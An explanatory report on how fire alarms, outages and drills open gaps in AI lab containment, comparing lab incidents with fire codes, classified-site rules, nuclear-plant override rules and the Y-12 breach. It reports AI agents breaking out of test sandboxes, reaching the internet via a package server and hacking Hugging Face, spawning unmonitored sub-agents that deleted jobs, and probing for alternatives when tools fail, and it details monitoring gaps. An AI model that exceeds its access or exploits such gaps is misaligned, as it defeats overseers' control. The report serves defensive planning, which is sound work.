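# How drills, outages and emergencies open gaps in AI containment

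## What AI containment is and why emergencies weaken it

AI containment is the set of barriers, monitors and rules that limit what an AI system can reach, do and learn. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply it to their own models during training and testing, and when their staff use those models for work. Agents, which are models connected to tools, now do much of that work. They can run commands, open files and call other services for hours with little human attention. A monitored system is a model or agent whose developer restricts and watches its actions.

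AI containment depends on ordinary conditions, such as the power being on, the logging service responding, and somebody being at a desk to refuse a request that looks wrong. A fire alarm, a crashed server or a security incident disrupts those conditions, and a drill, the planned rehearsal of an emergency, can disrupt them too. Some of the changes are deliberate and sensible. Doors unlock so that people can get out, and engineers receive extra access so that they can make repairs. But a developer who knows what an agent can do under normal conditions may never have worked out what it can do during a brief disruption that changes the state of many controls.

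How much those twenty minutes matter depends on what the agent would do with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. An agent without that motive can still do damage by making a mistake while nobody is watching.

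### What a lab contains, and how

The innermost barrier is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that shows the agent only part of the machine it runs on. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox usually restricts which files the agent can see, limits its network access, and withholds credentials unless somebody grants them. The paper adds that a sandbox gives full protection only if everything the agent does passes through it, so a single helper tool running outside the sandbox can undo that protection.

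Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service checks before granting access. Software holding a key can do whatever the key allows, even if the key was issued to someone else, so security engineers try to give each agent only the access its task needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an overview from an industry body, describes permissions that last for one task, one-time access to sensitive data, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. It describes granting a permission only when it is needed and revoking it right afterwards as an open research question, partly because this makes recurring jobs tedious.

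Network limits determine where data can go. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must now start with no internet access. The only connection allowed is to the model's own interface, the keys stay outside the sandbox, and testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Strict blocking causes problems because agents often need to install software. OpenAI used an internal server to supply software packages, and in July 2026 agents under test exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

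Containment also depends on monitoring. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspect, which blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Most monitoring is slower and less complete, so an emergency reduces coverage that already has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the company's document, gives the sampling rates for the monitors that review internal traffic after the fact. One of them covered 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that used tools, and 0.02% of the remainder. About 50 records a week went to human reviewers. Anthropic reported two weeks later that it had extended this kind of review to most internal use of agents.

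Labs also withhold details of their defences. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses of its monitoring only in an unredacted version of the risk report, to keep that description out of search indexes and training data, where a later model could learn of them.

These measures are supposed to back one another up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that evaluators inspect how developers constrain their own agents, treats sandboxes, file restrictions and network limits as the backstop when monitoring fails. They can't be relied on for this if they are weak or inconsistent. Anthropic conceded that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. A lab in that position has no second layer to fall back on if an outage disables the first.

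### The 2017 guidelines

Much of the thinking behind these arrangements is older than the systems they now hold. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes how to build a container for an intelligent program. It also explains why this was worth doing even though neither artificial general intelligence (a system comparable to a human at most cognitive tasks) nor anything like present-day agents existed. Its example of a safely enclosed AI is a program that played Atari games.

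Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens the researcher, reasonably assuming that people skip safety measures that get in their way. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient enough for a team that doesn't expect to build anything dangerous. Medium containment adds overhead but keeps the cost of the project within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe it will hold against a superintelligence. Proposals include limiting the AI to a few yes/no answers that are shuffled before anyone reads them, running it entirely as a computation on encrypted data, or housing it in a data centre in some very inaccessible place. Babcock and colleagues expected competition between developers to rule out heavy containment, and so far they have been right. By their scale,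 most of what the labs describe in 2026 is light, with some medium measures added after things went wrong.

The medium measures include outside supervision in real time, with redundancy, "tested using appropriately varied drills". The guidelines give no further detail, but a reasonable reading is that drills should vary in scenario and timing, because a team that rehearses one scenario at one fixed hour has shown only that it can handle that case. The nearest equivalent in the labs' recent accounts is red-teaming, in which testers attack a defence to find its flaws. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. Such tests can cover less than their descriptions suggest. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) needed a correction to make clear that the red-teaming it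 described had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole. Attacking a working monitor also doesn't test what happens when the monitor is down or its operators have evacuated the building.

The guidelines also list information to keep from the AI, because knowing about the people and systems that contain it may help it escape. The list includes personal details about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware the AI runs on. In an ordinary company this would look like security through obscurity, which is often criticized for relying on secrets that outsiders eventually discover. Babcock and colleagues answered that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. People now dispute that premise, which is harder to defend when models train on much of the web.

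The guidelines assumed that very few staff would deal with the AI directly, so a lab could screen and train each of them. But between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that hired them, exchanged messages with Anthropic's models. The guidelines' warnings about human error have held up better. One was that developers might ignore or disable an alarm that seemed to produce false positives, and Anthropic found in 2026 that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments for that reason. The guidelines also warned that high stakes bring stress and mistakes, and that an act that releases an AI, such as plugging something in, can look harmless to a non-expert. Both of these warnings apply to a machine room during a fire or power cut, though neither was written about such events.

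### How locks and software fail

Engineers decide in advance what a control does when it loses power or crashes, and they have separate vocabularies for doors and for software.

A fail-safe lock releases when it loses power. The magnetic lock on an office's main exit is fail-safe because it needs current to hold the door shut. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside when the power fails. A pharmacy's storeroom may have one, so that during a power cut nobody in the corridor can get in, but a person inside can still turn the handle and leave. The "safe" in "fail-safe" refers to the people in the building. Fail-safe is the riskier design for whatever the lock was protecting, so the term can easily mislead when building managers and AI researchers talk to each other.

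Software can be designed to fail open or fail closed. An office mail filter that fails open lets messages through unscanned when it crashes. A shop's card terminal fails closed if it refuses the sale when it cannot reach the bank. The same choice arises when the control is a person. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour about the most severe warnings from its monitors. Without a tool to stop the agent automatically, an unanswered page leaves it running. OpenAI is working on tools to end an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time, which would make the arrangement fail closed.

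A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute for a control that is out of service. For example, when a car park's gate breaks, the owner posts a guard there until the gate is repaired. OpenAI uses a similar term, "compensating controls", for additional defences against attacks on the control system itself, and these defences can be permanent.

Doors and software don't have to follow the same policy. A lab can let its exits unlock and still have its agents halt, because a locked exit can kill people, whereas stopping a research agent usually loses some computing time and delays a result.

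### Three kinds of gap

An emergency can weaken containment in three ways: a barrier opens, a monitor stops seeing, or information reaches the monitored system.

A barrier opens when it stops keeping the system from a resource. An engineer may lift a network rule so that a backup can download, a filter may fail open, or an administrator may hand out a powerful credential because the usual approver is unreachable. None of these requires an attack. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, a misconfiguration gave an outside tester's environment internet access, and the models used it. Closing the barrier again is often quick, but finding out what passed through while it was open can take months.

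When a monitor fails, the system may have exactly the same access as before, but nobody learns how it uses that access. The unwatched interval runs from the loss of monitoring until monitoring returns or the system stops, and it can be long if the failure is silent. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on some 133 million exchanges in its contractors' traffic. One setting had switched off both a barrier (the filters) and a monitor (the record of what they would have flagged). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious matter in the company's risk report. Anthropic had kept transcripts, however, and a later search of them found no evidence of concerning misuse. Stored records can shorten an unwatched interval after the fact if they come from a source the failure didn't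 affect.

The monitored system can gain information that would help it get past its limits when people write that information somewhere it can read. Emergencies produce a lot of such writing: a password pasted into a chat channel, a response plan in a shared folder, a note that logging will be off until six, a calendar entry for the next drill. This gap is probably the hardest to reverse. Staff can replace a password within the hour, but they can't easily change how their team responds to an alarm, and text that enters a training set may also influence later models.

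A power cut or a failed service can also remove both a control and the record of it at the same time. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that a claim of containment needs a record showing that the relevant control was active while the system ran. Without that record, the lab may be unable to show afterwards whether anything went wrong.

### What software gains from an emergency

Software can't leave through a door, so a released lock on a fire door weakens AI containment only indirectly, mostly because people have left the room or someone else can now reach the equipment.

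If an engineer leaves during an alarm while an agent is still working under the engineer's login, the agent keeps its access, but the person who might have noticed a bad step is gone. A case at Anthropic, which didn't involve an alarm, shows what can go wrong when agents are unmonitored. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered any of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had vanished. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

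Besides unattended sessions, an AI can use credentials, network paths and text to get around its containment. The agents in the OpenAI incident used a shared password, a server with a route to the outside, and notes that other agents had left, none of which required a person to let them out.

Outages may also change how agents behave. Anthropic warns that when an evaluation's target is offline, agents will often look for other ways to finish the task, including ways outside the permitted scope. OpenAI found the same tendency in training, where models probed their surroundings more when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. In an emergency, then, a failed service can both remove a control and give the agent a reason to try something new.

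The evidence is uneven. The AI cases come from outages, restarts and exercises, especially security tests that ran in badly sealed environments. Anthropic has described four incidents involving such tests. No known containment failure at an AI lab has been connected to a building evacuation. The closest case comes from a February 2026 post by tagir_valeev, whose colleague mentioned a fire alarm in an office chat channel. The company's AI assistant replied privately that the siren was a scheduled test and there was no need to leave, but the alarm was real. Such a reply is dangerous to people, but it was not a containment failure. Any account of how an evacuation would affect a lab's controls is therefore an inference from hospitals, nuclear plants and other places that have to keep something secure while people get out.

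The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set that contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered in August. A lab that lost its monitoring during an evacuation would have fewer transcripts to search.

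## Fire alarms and evacuations: when safety rules override locks

In a fire, safety codes override a company's security rules, starting with the doors. US states generally start from model codes and amend them. The International Code Council publishes the International Building Code (IBC) and a companion fire code, and the National Fire Protection Association publishes NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code. The rules below come mostly from the 2024 model codes, so they won't match every building. Nobody wrote them for AI companies, and the International Code Council concedes that its requirements did not originally account for data centres.

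### From the detector to the all-clear

An alarm begins when a detector senses smoke, a sprinkler starts to flow, or someone pulls a manual alarm box. This signals an alarm panel, which sounds the sirens and, if wired to do so, cuts the current to certain locks. These are often electromagnetic locks, in which a magnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door.

The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Sensor release of electrically locked egress doors* requires doors with a motion sensor to unlock when somebody approaches from inside, when the alarm or sprinklers activate, and when the power fails. A "PUSH TO EXIT" button must also cut power to the lock directly, independently of other electronics, for at least 30 seconds. After an alarm, the door stays unlocked until somebody resets the system. This rightly puts the safety of the people inside first, but it also means that anyone can walk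 in until the reset.

The effect of a power cut is less predictable because some locks have batteries. A system designer who fits four to eight hours of backup power reported on iDigHardware (2023), a website about door hardware and building codes, that officials in different states disagreed about how the rules treat it. The site calls the question a grey area, and another reader said that Chicago forbids backup power on magnetic locks. During a power cut, a lab's front door might unlock immediately in one city but stay locked for hours in another.

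Firefighters can get in even if the locks don't release. According to NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), guidance for US government research buildings, they can use a key or an access card from a key box, or force the door with a tool. Afterward, somebody resets the panel, the magnets lock the doors again and people go back in.

### Which doors have to unlock

Fire codes protect the way out of a building. They don't require a fire alarm to unlock every door from the outside, though many people believe they do. Most doors with card readers never block the way out, because the reader controls only entry and the handle or push bar on the inside works with or without power. According to iDigHardware's *Fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026), the model codes don't require this kind of lock to respond to a fire alarm, or even require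 the building to have an alarm.

A server room can have a fail-secure lock with a card reader on the corridor side and an ordinary lever on the inside, and still keep out people without access during an alarm. NIH recommends fail-secure locks for high-value and hazardous areas, including biocontainment laboratories, as long as people can get out. On some fire doors, the alarm must make the latch engage, because an unlatched door may not stay closed during a fire.

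Misunderstanding these safety rules can make a building less secure. One of the site's readers complained of repeatedly having to add a motion sensor, an exit button and a fail-safe lock to doors that people could always open from the inside with the handle. With that equipment, the door unlocks at every alarm and outsiders can get in, whereas before it would have stayed locked to them.

The 2024 codes, as iDigHardware describes them, treat the common types of door as follows.

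| Door | Effect of a fire alarm | Who can then enter |
|---|---|---|
| Card reader outside, free handle inside | None required, though a fire door must latch | People with a card or key |
| Magnetic lock with a motion sensor | Unlocks until somebody resets the alarm | Anyone |
| Magnetic lock with a release switch in the handle or push bar | None required, but the lock must release if power fails | People with a card, unless power fails |
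| Stair door that is locked on the stair side | Unlocks but stays latched | Anyone on the stairs |
| Lift-lobby door into a tenant's office | Unlocks until reset, unless the alarm came from a manual box | Anyone in the lobby |
| Delayed-exit door | The usual 15- or 30-second delay ends when automatic detection or sprinklers activate | Depends on the hardware outside |

The exception for manual boxes presumably stops a person in the lobby from opening an office by pulling the nearest alarm. Stair doors are a bigger problem for a lab that rents one floor of a tower. They must unlock so that people who meet smoke on the stairs can leave the stairwell and look for another exit. An architect whose tenants wanted to keep one another out asked whether this would let strangers onto their floors, and the site's answer was yes. The lab should therefore assume that anybody on the stairs can reach its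 corridors during an alarm. It needs locked rooms off those corridors that people inside can always open, and it can't block the route between the stairs and the other exits.

Some companies lock people in until the fire alarm releases the door. According to iDigHardware, this is illegal in most places, with exceptions for detention, certain health-care units, some lift lobbies and short delays on approved doors. A lab worried about employees taking hardware out of the building can search bags or put an alarm on the door, but it generally can't lock staff in until the fire alarm sounds.

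Double-door vestibules make this problem harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, calls for them at every entry and exit of a lab's most secure areas. Interlocking doors stop one person from slipping in behind another. According to iDigHardware's *Catching up* (2025), the model codes do not yet include requirements for interlocks, but the 2027 editions will. Until then, a lab that wants a vestibule should agree with the local fire official on how both doors will open in an alarm before construction starts.

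The draft also requires two authorised people in these areas at all times and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance. An evacuation breaks the two-person rule, and a fire crew will not meet the escort requirement. The US government security catalogue that the draft builds on warns organisations to consider the risks of two-person approval when safety requires an immediate response.

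### Prisons, hospitals and paused software

Prisons are the closest parallel to AI containment in the building codes because they have to keep their occupants in during a fire. iDigHardware's *Places of detention or restraint* (2023) quotes the International Building Code's description of those occupants as "generally incapable of self-preservation" because of security measures outside their control. The codes allow operators to lock occupants in, subject to extensive requirements.

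The usual strategy is to defend in place, which means that staff move people away from the fire into another protected part of the building instead of sending everyone outside. Smoke barriers divide the building into compartments, and sprinklers and alarms are compulsory. In the most restrictive type of prison, where staff may have to unlock doors by hand, smoke-tight partitions must separate each sleeping area from its neighbours and from the corridor.

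In prisons where staff unlock doors remotely, the controls must be outside the living areas so that nobody has to walk into smoke to use them. For two of the five security levels, the IBC requires that the smallest number of staff ever on duty be able to release the locks within two minutes, according to iDigHardware's *Prison egress* (2012). At one of those levels, a prison doesn't need remote release if staff can get everyone to a refuge area within three minutes by opening no more than ten locks with no more than two keys. Powered locks also need a manual release at the door. Doors that staff have opened remotely in an emergency must not relock automatically unless somebody at the control point takes a specific action.

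The article followed a fire that killed hundreds of people in an overcrowded Honduran prison. Many were still locked in their cells, reportedly because the only employee with keys had left in the panic. A US correctional officer commented that their prison had replaced its remote controls with manual locks, so one officer with one key would have to open 65 doors.

Hospitals may lock the exits of units such as memory care and maternity. These doors must normally unlock automatically when smoke is detected, the sprinklers activate or the power fails, and all clinical staff must be able to unlock them. Safety codes allow exceptions to automatic unlocking in psychiatric units and in nurseries that guard against abduction, where staff decide when to unlock the doors.

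Much of this applies to software, except that staff pause agents instead of releasing people. A lab needs a pause control that works from outside the building, has a backup, and is quick enough for the smallest shift to use. An engineer who has to find and stop each agent by hand is in the same position as the officer with 65 doors. As with the relocking rule, a paused agent should not resume just because the alarm has stopped.

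Other parts of these rules don't carry over to AI containment. Emergency release doesn't, because a fire gives a lab no reason to let an agent out of its sandbox or grant it more access. An agent that runs something physical, such as a cooling system, needs a separate plan. A smoke-tight wall won't contain an agent with a working network connection. A lab also can't apply the detention rules to its employees, because they aren't detainees.

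Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Applying NFPA 101 in mission critical facilities* describes process-control centres where staff may delay evacuation to shut a process down in an orderly way, as long as they still have a safe way out. Running research agents is a poor reason to claim this exception, because someone at another site can pause the agents.

### How classified sites evacuate

Governments have long had to evacuate rooms that hold secrets, and their rules cover what people leave behind. GCSB's *Emergency Procedures* (2025), part of New Zealand's information security manual, requires agencies to secure classified information and systems before they evacuate. Staff should put away storage media, log off and lock the safes, as they would at the end of the day. The manual's reason, which also matters for AI labs, is that an attacker could use the evacuation to exploit documents, applications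 or databases that a user had already opened, or to act under that user's credentials.

The manual lets staff leave without securing anything if it is "immediately obvious" that stopping to do so would cause or worsen serious injury or death. They must then notify the chief warden or floor warden as soon as possible, and somebody should secure the site once it is safe. This exception is weak because it relies on frightened people to judge the danger on the spot. Someone who can't see the fire may stay to close a safe when they should leave.

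US rules for contractors with security clearance are less specific. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* requires them to have emergency procedures that are as simple and practical as possible, and to promptly report any emergency that leaves them unable to protect classified material. Under an emergency card from Joint Base San Antonio (2024), a US military base, staff must lock classified material in a safe, but never endanger anyone to do so. Afterwards they must inspect the safes for tampering and write down the name of every responder who entered the area.

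For the rooms that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* requires an emergency plan and at least one drill a year. Fire crews must be allowed in with their equipment, and staff escort them as far as is practical. If responders see classified information, they sign a statement about it when feasible. An unoccupied room needs an approved combination lock and an active intrusion alarm, and an electronic card reader alone does not count as securing it. A room can therefore be shut after an evacuation and still be unsecured. (US nuclear plants can go further and formally suspend some security measures in an emergency.)

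Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, prepares its fire crews for emergencies with guided tours of two buildings, according to *LAFD*, a training handout (Rutherford, 2017). One of the buildings houses some of the world's largest computers, mostly in high-security rooms. The tours are planned to last about two hours and cover entrances, layout, evacuation procedures and hazards. Firefighters leave personal phones and cameras outside. In a real emergency, guards open the outer gates and escort the crews to where they need to go.

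This arrangement is sensible because a crew that knows the building is less likely to break down the wrong door, but it requires the laboratory to write down a lot about its defences. The handout, which Los Alamos approved for public release, includes maps and instructions for getting in during a power cut. An AI lab preparing similar notes could give firefighters a paper copy, leave another at the front desk, and keep the file out of any folder its agents can search.

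### What an AI lab should do differently

The New Zealand rule about logging off is the best place for an AI lab to start, but it isn't enough. An agent may keep working after its user logs off, because it may be running on a server elsewhere with its own access token. The lab has to pause the agent itself or suspend its credentials on the server.

An AI lab's emergency plan shouldn't rely on a particular person being present. CISA's *Occupant Emergency Programs* (2024), a guide for US federal buildings, describes a building with 30 agencies on 40 floors whose old plan required named floor wardens. After the pandemic, most of the agencies couldn't guarantee that any staff would be in on a given day. The new plan made each agency responsible for having enough trained people to cover the necessary jobs. AI labs with hybrid work will have the same difficulty, but they can automate more of the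 response.

Outside responders are unlikely to be interested in a lab's models. The greater risk is probably that someone else will walk in through a door the fire alarm has unlocked, or that an employee will read out a password or door code to help a responder move quickly. This becomes an AI problem if a monitored AI system can read the feed from a live camera or microphone. For example, a meeting assistant left running could transcribe a conversation about which alarms have stopped working.

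The intelligence community's rules address the same risk from human eavesdroppers. Under ODNI's specifications, a camera watching the entrance must not show classified material through an open door or reveal people's PINs. Emergency loudspeakers may carry sound into the room, but a two-way system needs a strong safety or security reason and must alert the occupants when it is active. A lab could likewise keep security cameras recording for human guards but cut off any model's access to the feeds. Meeting assistants can stop when the alarm sounds.

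The connection between the alarm panel and the lab's software should also be one-way, so that the panel can send a signal that pauses agents but no agent can send a signal to the panel. An agent that could trigger the alarm could empty the floor and unlock some of the doors.

### A floor evacuated for 40 minutes

Suppose a lab rents the sixth floor of a shared tower. Forty people are there supervising 25 agents, most of which run on servers in another city. At 10:00 a battery overheats in the kitchen and sets off a smoke detector.

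The fire alarm panel sounds the alarm and releases the magnetic lock on the main entrance. The stair doors unlock from the stair side. The server room stays locked from the corridor, but the technician inside turns the handle and leaves. The panel also signals the lab's software, which locks every workstation on the floor and turns off the meeting assistants.

The same signal pauses the 25 agents, so the people on the sixth floor only have to leave. Each agent finishes or abandons its current action and can't start another, and the servers suspend its credentials. Logging continues because the log servers are elsewhere. Agents whose supervisors work at another site also keep running, since somebody is still watching them. If the alarm signal never reaches the software, a separate rule that pauses agents when monitoring is lost may still stop them.

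By 10:05 everyone is outside. An employee tells the floor warden that the server-room door was propped open for a delivery, and the warden phones the on-call security engineer, who works from another building. Nobody goes back to close the door. The engineer checks the agents and finds that 24 have paused. The remaining agent had started a helper under a different credential, and both are still running, so the engineer revokes their keys. In the Anthropic case, too, a helper started by another agent deleted the jobs.

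The fire crew arrives at 10:10, collects a key from the building manager and goes up without an escort. The lab posts a guard outside the street entrance as a compensatory measure. The guard can keep strangers out without access to the lab's secrets, but can't stop people from other floors who are already on the stairs. Anyone still in the building can therefore reach the sixth floor, including the open server room.

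At 10:30 the fire officer declares the building safe and the manager resets the panel. Two employees go up first. They confirm that the entrance has locked again, check the server room for missing or unfamiliar equipment, close the room, and record which firefighters went in. At 10:40 the others return and log in. Their agents stay paused until the engineer responsible for each one has checked its state and restarted it.

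Pausing 25 agents for 40 minutes loses about 17 agent-hours of work, plus restart time, even if the alarm is false. That loss is small compared with the risk of letting 25 agents run unsupervised, and pausing them means nobody has to choose between stopping an agent and leaving the building.

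## Who may override a control, and for how long

A magnetic lock on a fire exit releases automatically when the alarm sounds. Most other controls stay in place during an emergency unless a person decides to lift them. An authorised override is a decision to temporarily switch off or bypass a control, under rules the organisation wrote beforehand.

Suppose the card reader on a hospital's drug cabinet fails at 2 a.m., and a patient needs a drug from it. The duty pharmacist tells a nurse by phone to use the spare key. The rules for this override have seven parts. The trigger is a broken reader and a patient who can't wait. The approver is the duty pharmacist, and the scope is one cabinet. The time limit is 6 a.m., when the day pharmacist arrives. As a substitute for the reader's log, a second nurse counts the drugs. The record lists who phoned, who opened the cabinet and what they took out.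 Reinstatement means the reader works again, the key is back in its place and the stock count adds up.

If the rules don't limit which cabinets the spare key opens or how long someone can keep it, it may open every cabinet on the ward or still be in somebody's pocket a week later.

### Suspending security at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants use armed guards, locked areas, searches and intrusion alarms to prevent sabotage. These can get in the way during an accident, for example if a repair crew has to queue at a search point while a pump overheats. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first let plants depart from their licence conditions in an emergency, and in 1986 it extended this to security measures, according to its notice about an Iowa plant, *NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2019).

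The present rule allows nuclear power plants to suspend security measures in an emergency or in severe weather. It is paragraph (p) of *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.55(p)).

| Part | Emergency | Severe weather |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate need to protect public health and safety, with no adequate permitted alternative apparent | Immediate need to protect the security staff, with no adequate permitted alternative apparent |
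| Approver | A licensed senior operator or, at some newer plants, a generally licensed reactor operator | The same, with input from the security supervisor or manager |
| Scope | Any security measure in the section | The affected security measures |
| Time limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Substitute | None specified in paragraph (p) | None specified in paragraph (p) |
| Record | Call to the NRC within four hours, written report within 60 days | The same |
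| Reinstatement | As soon as conditions permit | The same |

Whether an operator may override a control depends on whether a better option is "immediately apparent". The operator has to prove only that none was obvious at the time, even if one existed. That is a reasonable standard for somebody with seconds to decide, but it also excuses an operator who missed a better option because nobody had prepared one.

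The approver is a licensed senior operator from the control room, not someone from the security department. This operator directs the people who run the reactor and so can judge whether the plant needs the door open. In a storm the security supervisor also has a say, presumably because the guards are the ones in danger. Approval must come before the action. The rule sets only a minimum, so a plant can require approval from someone more senior.

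Ordinary changes need a second person's agreement. Plants have two alarm stations, and an operator in one can't disable a lock at a protected entrance without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other. In an emergency, one person's approval is enough. This exception allows a faster response but removes a safeguard against a dishonest or mistaken employee.

The time limit is the weakest part. "As soon as conditions permit" sets no deadline and names nobody to decide when conditions have improved. This may work well enough for a storm, because everyone can see when it has passed. But a firewall rule that an engineer opened during a repair can stay open for months without causing any trouble that staff would notice.

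The reporting rules partly make up for the missing deadline. US plants once had to report every physical security event within an hour, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) introduced limits that vary with the event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), a plant has 15 minutes to report an attack and four hours to report a suspension. If a failure could let somebody in and staff didn't put a substitute in place in time, the plant has eight hours to report it. If they did, the plant only has to log the failure within 24 hours. The regulator therefore hears about a deliberate suspension sooner than about most accidental failures, which is sensible because an outsider should check the reasons for lowering the defences.

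The written report must give the cause, any human error, any substitute measures, and whether earlier fixes for the same problem had failed. In an emergency, a plant may report some protected security details over an ordinary phone line, so secrecy rules loosen as well as access rules. In its internal records, the plant may keep sensitive details in a separate file open only to people who need them. An AI lab could copy this by writing "monitoring fault, see security team" in the general incident tracker and keeping the technical details in a restricted file.

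Paragraph (p) doesn't require a substitute for a suspended measure, but other parts of the section cover substitutes for broken equipment. Those substitutes must give equivalent protection, and staff must put them in place within the times set by the plant's security plan. Repaired equipment must pass a test before it returns to service.

### When safety and security conflict

Nuclear plants can avoid some emergency overrides by finding conflicts between safety and security earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), known as 10 CFR 73.58, requires an operating plant to assess, before making a change, how it could harm safety or security. This covers planned and unexpected work, including maintenance, new procedures and changes to who can enter an area. If staff find a possible conflict, they must tell the people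 affected and take steps to preserve both.

For example, a security team might want to lock a gate that operators use to reach a valve. Under 73.58, the two teams should discover this conflict before anyone fits the lock. An AI lab faces similar conflicts in software. A new rule that blocks outbound network access may also block the messages that page the on-call engineer. A tool that pauses every agent may also pause the one that copies logs to a backup.

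The rule on who may approve an override shows how an emergency procedure can go out of date. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed certified fuel handlers, who are trained but unlicensed operators, to approve emergency departures from the licence at permanently shut-down plants. It didn't make the same change to the security rule. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) moved the clause on suspending security measures to its present place but still required approval from a licensed senior operator, whom these plants no longer need to employ.

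NextEra, the owner of the Duane Arnold plant, planned to close it in late 2020. In February 2019 it asked the NRC to let certified fuel handlers, as well as senior operators, approve the suspension of security measures. The NRC agreed in November, but the change would apply only after the plant had permanently shut down and removed the fuel from the reactor. The NRC reasoned that the fuel handlers had suitable training and that the criteria for suspending a measure would stay the same. Without the exemption, the company would have had to keep a senior operator available for little reason, or face a storm without anyone who could lawfully approve a suspension.

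AI labs reorganise far more often than nuclear plants close. A procedure that requires approval from the "head of model security" fails if a reorganisation eliminates that job, and staff may find out only during an outage. A lab should check its list of approvers whenever its teams change.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a large revision of its security rules under an executive order to reduce the burden on reactor owners. The proposal keeps the four-hour report and leaves the suspension clause almost unchanged. In severe weather a plant could suspend "any" measures instead of "affected" ones, but only if the guards' safety immediately required it. The clause still doesn't mention certified fuel handlers, though a separate rule on closing plants, which was also pending, may deal with them.

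The proposal's bigger change is to delete 73.58. One sentence in 73.55 would still require plants to assess and manage harmful effects before making changes. The rules would no longer list the activities to assess or explicitly require plants to tell the affected staff and take protective steps. The NRC considers that level of detail more suitable for guidance, which plants don't have to follow. It estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

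The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the revision would let owners dramatically weaken their defences and was meant to save them money. This criticism applies less to the suspension clause than to other parts of the proposal, such as dropping the minimum of ten armed responders. In late October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, so the proposal was apparently not yet final.

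### How substitutes failed at Y-12

Y-12 is a site in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Energy Department, so the NRC's rules don't apply there. Some of its guards saw the scenarios for a 2003 test attack in advance, but by 2012 it had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. It planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

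Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 weapons site and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures in equipment, staffing and oversight. A fixed camera covering the area where they entered had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 had rated its cameras "security significant", so the department's requirement to start work on "critical" equipment within 24 hours did not apply. At least one other weapons site rated its cameras critical.

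Another security feature had stopped working, and nobody knew for how long. Staff had been testing whether the equipment sent a signal, not whether all its functions worked. According to at least one guard, the feature would have revealed the intruders before they cut the innermost fence.

To compensate for broken equipment, Y-12 was supposed to send a guard to look whenever an alarm went off. This depended on a guard going promptly and looking carefully every time. That night alarms went off at once, and no guard went promptly. One officer checked with a movable camera, which site rules didn't allow for this purpose unless it was locked in position. The camera showed the intruders, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car to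 take a phone call, and noticed the intruders only when they walked up to surrender.

False alarms probably contributed. A senior official told the inspector general that false alarms and overuse of compensatory measures may have made the guards complacent. People who are repeatedly sent to check false alarms learn to expect nothing. Nobody told the guards at the start of a shift which equipment was broken, so they often discovered a fault only when they tried to use a device during an alarm.

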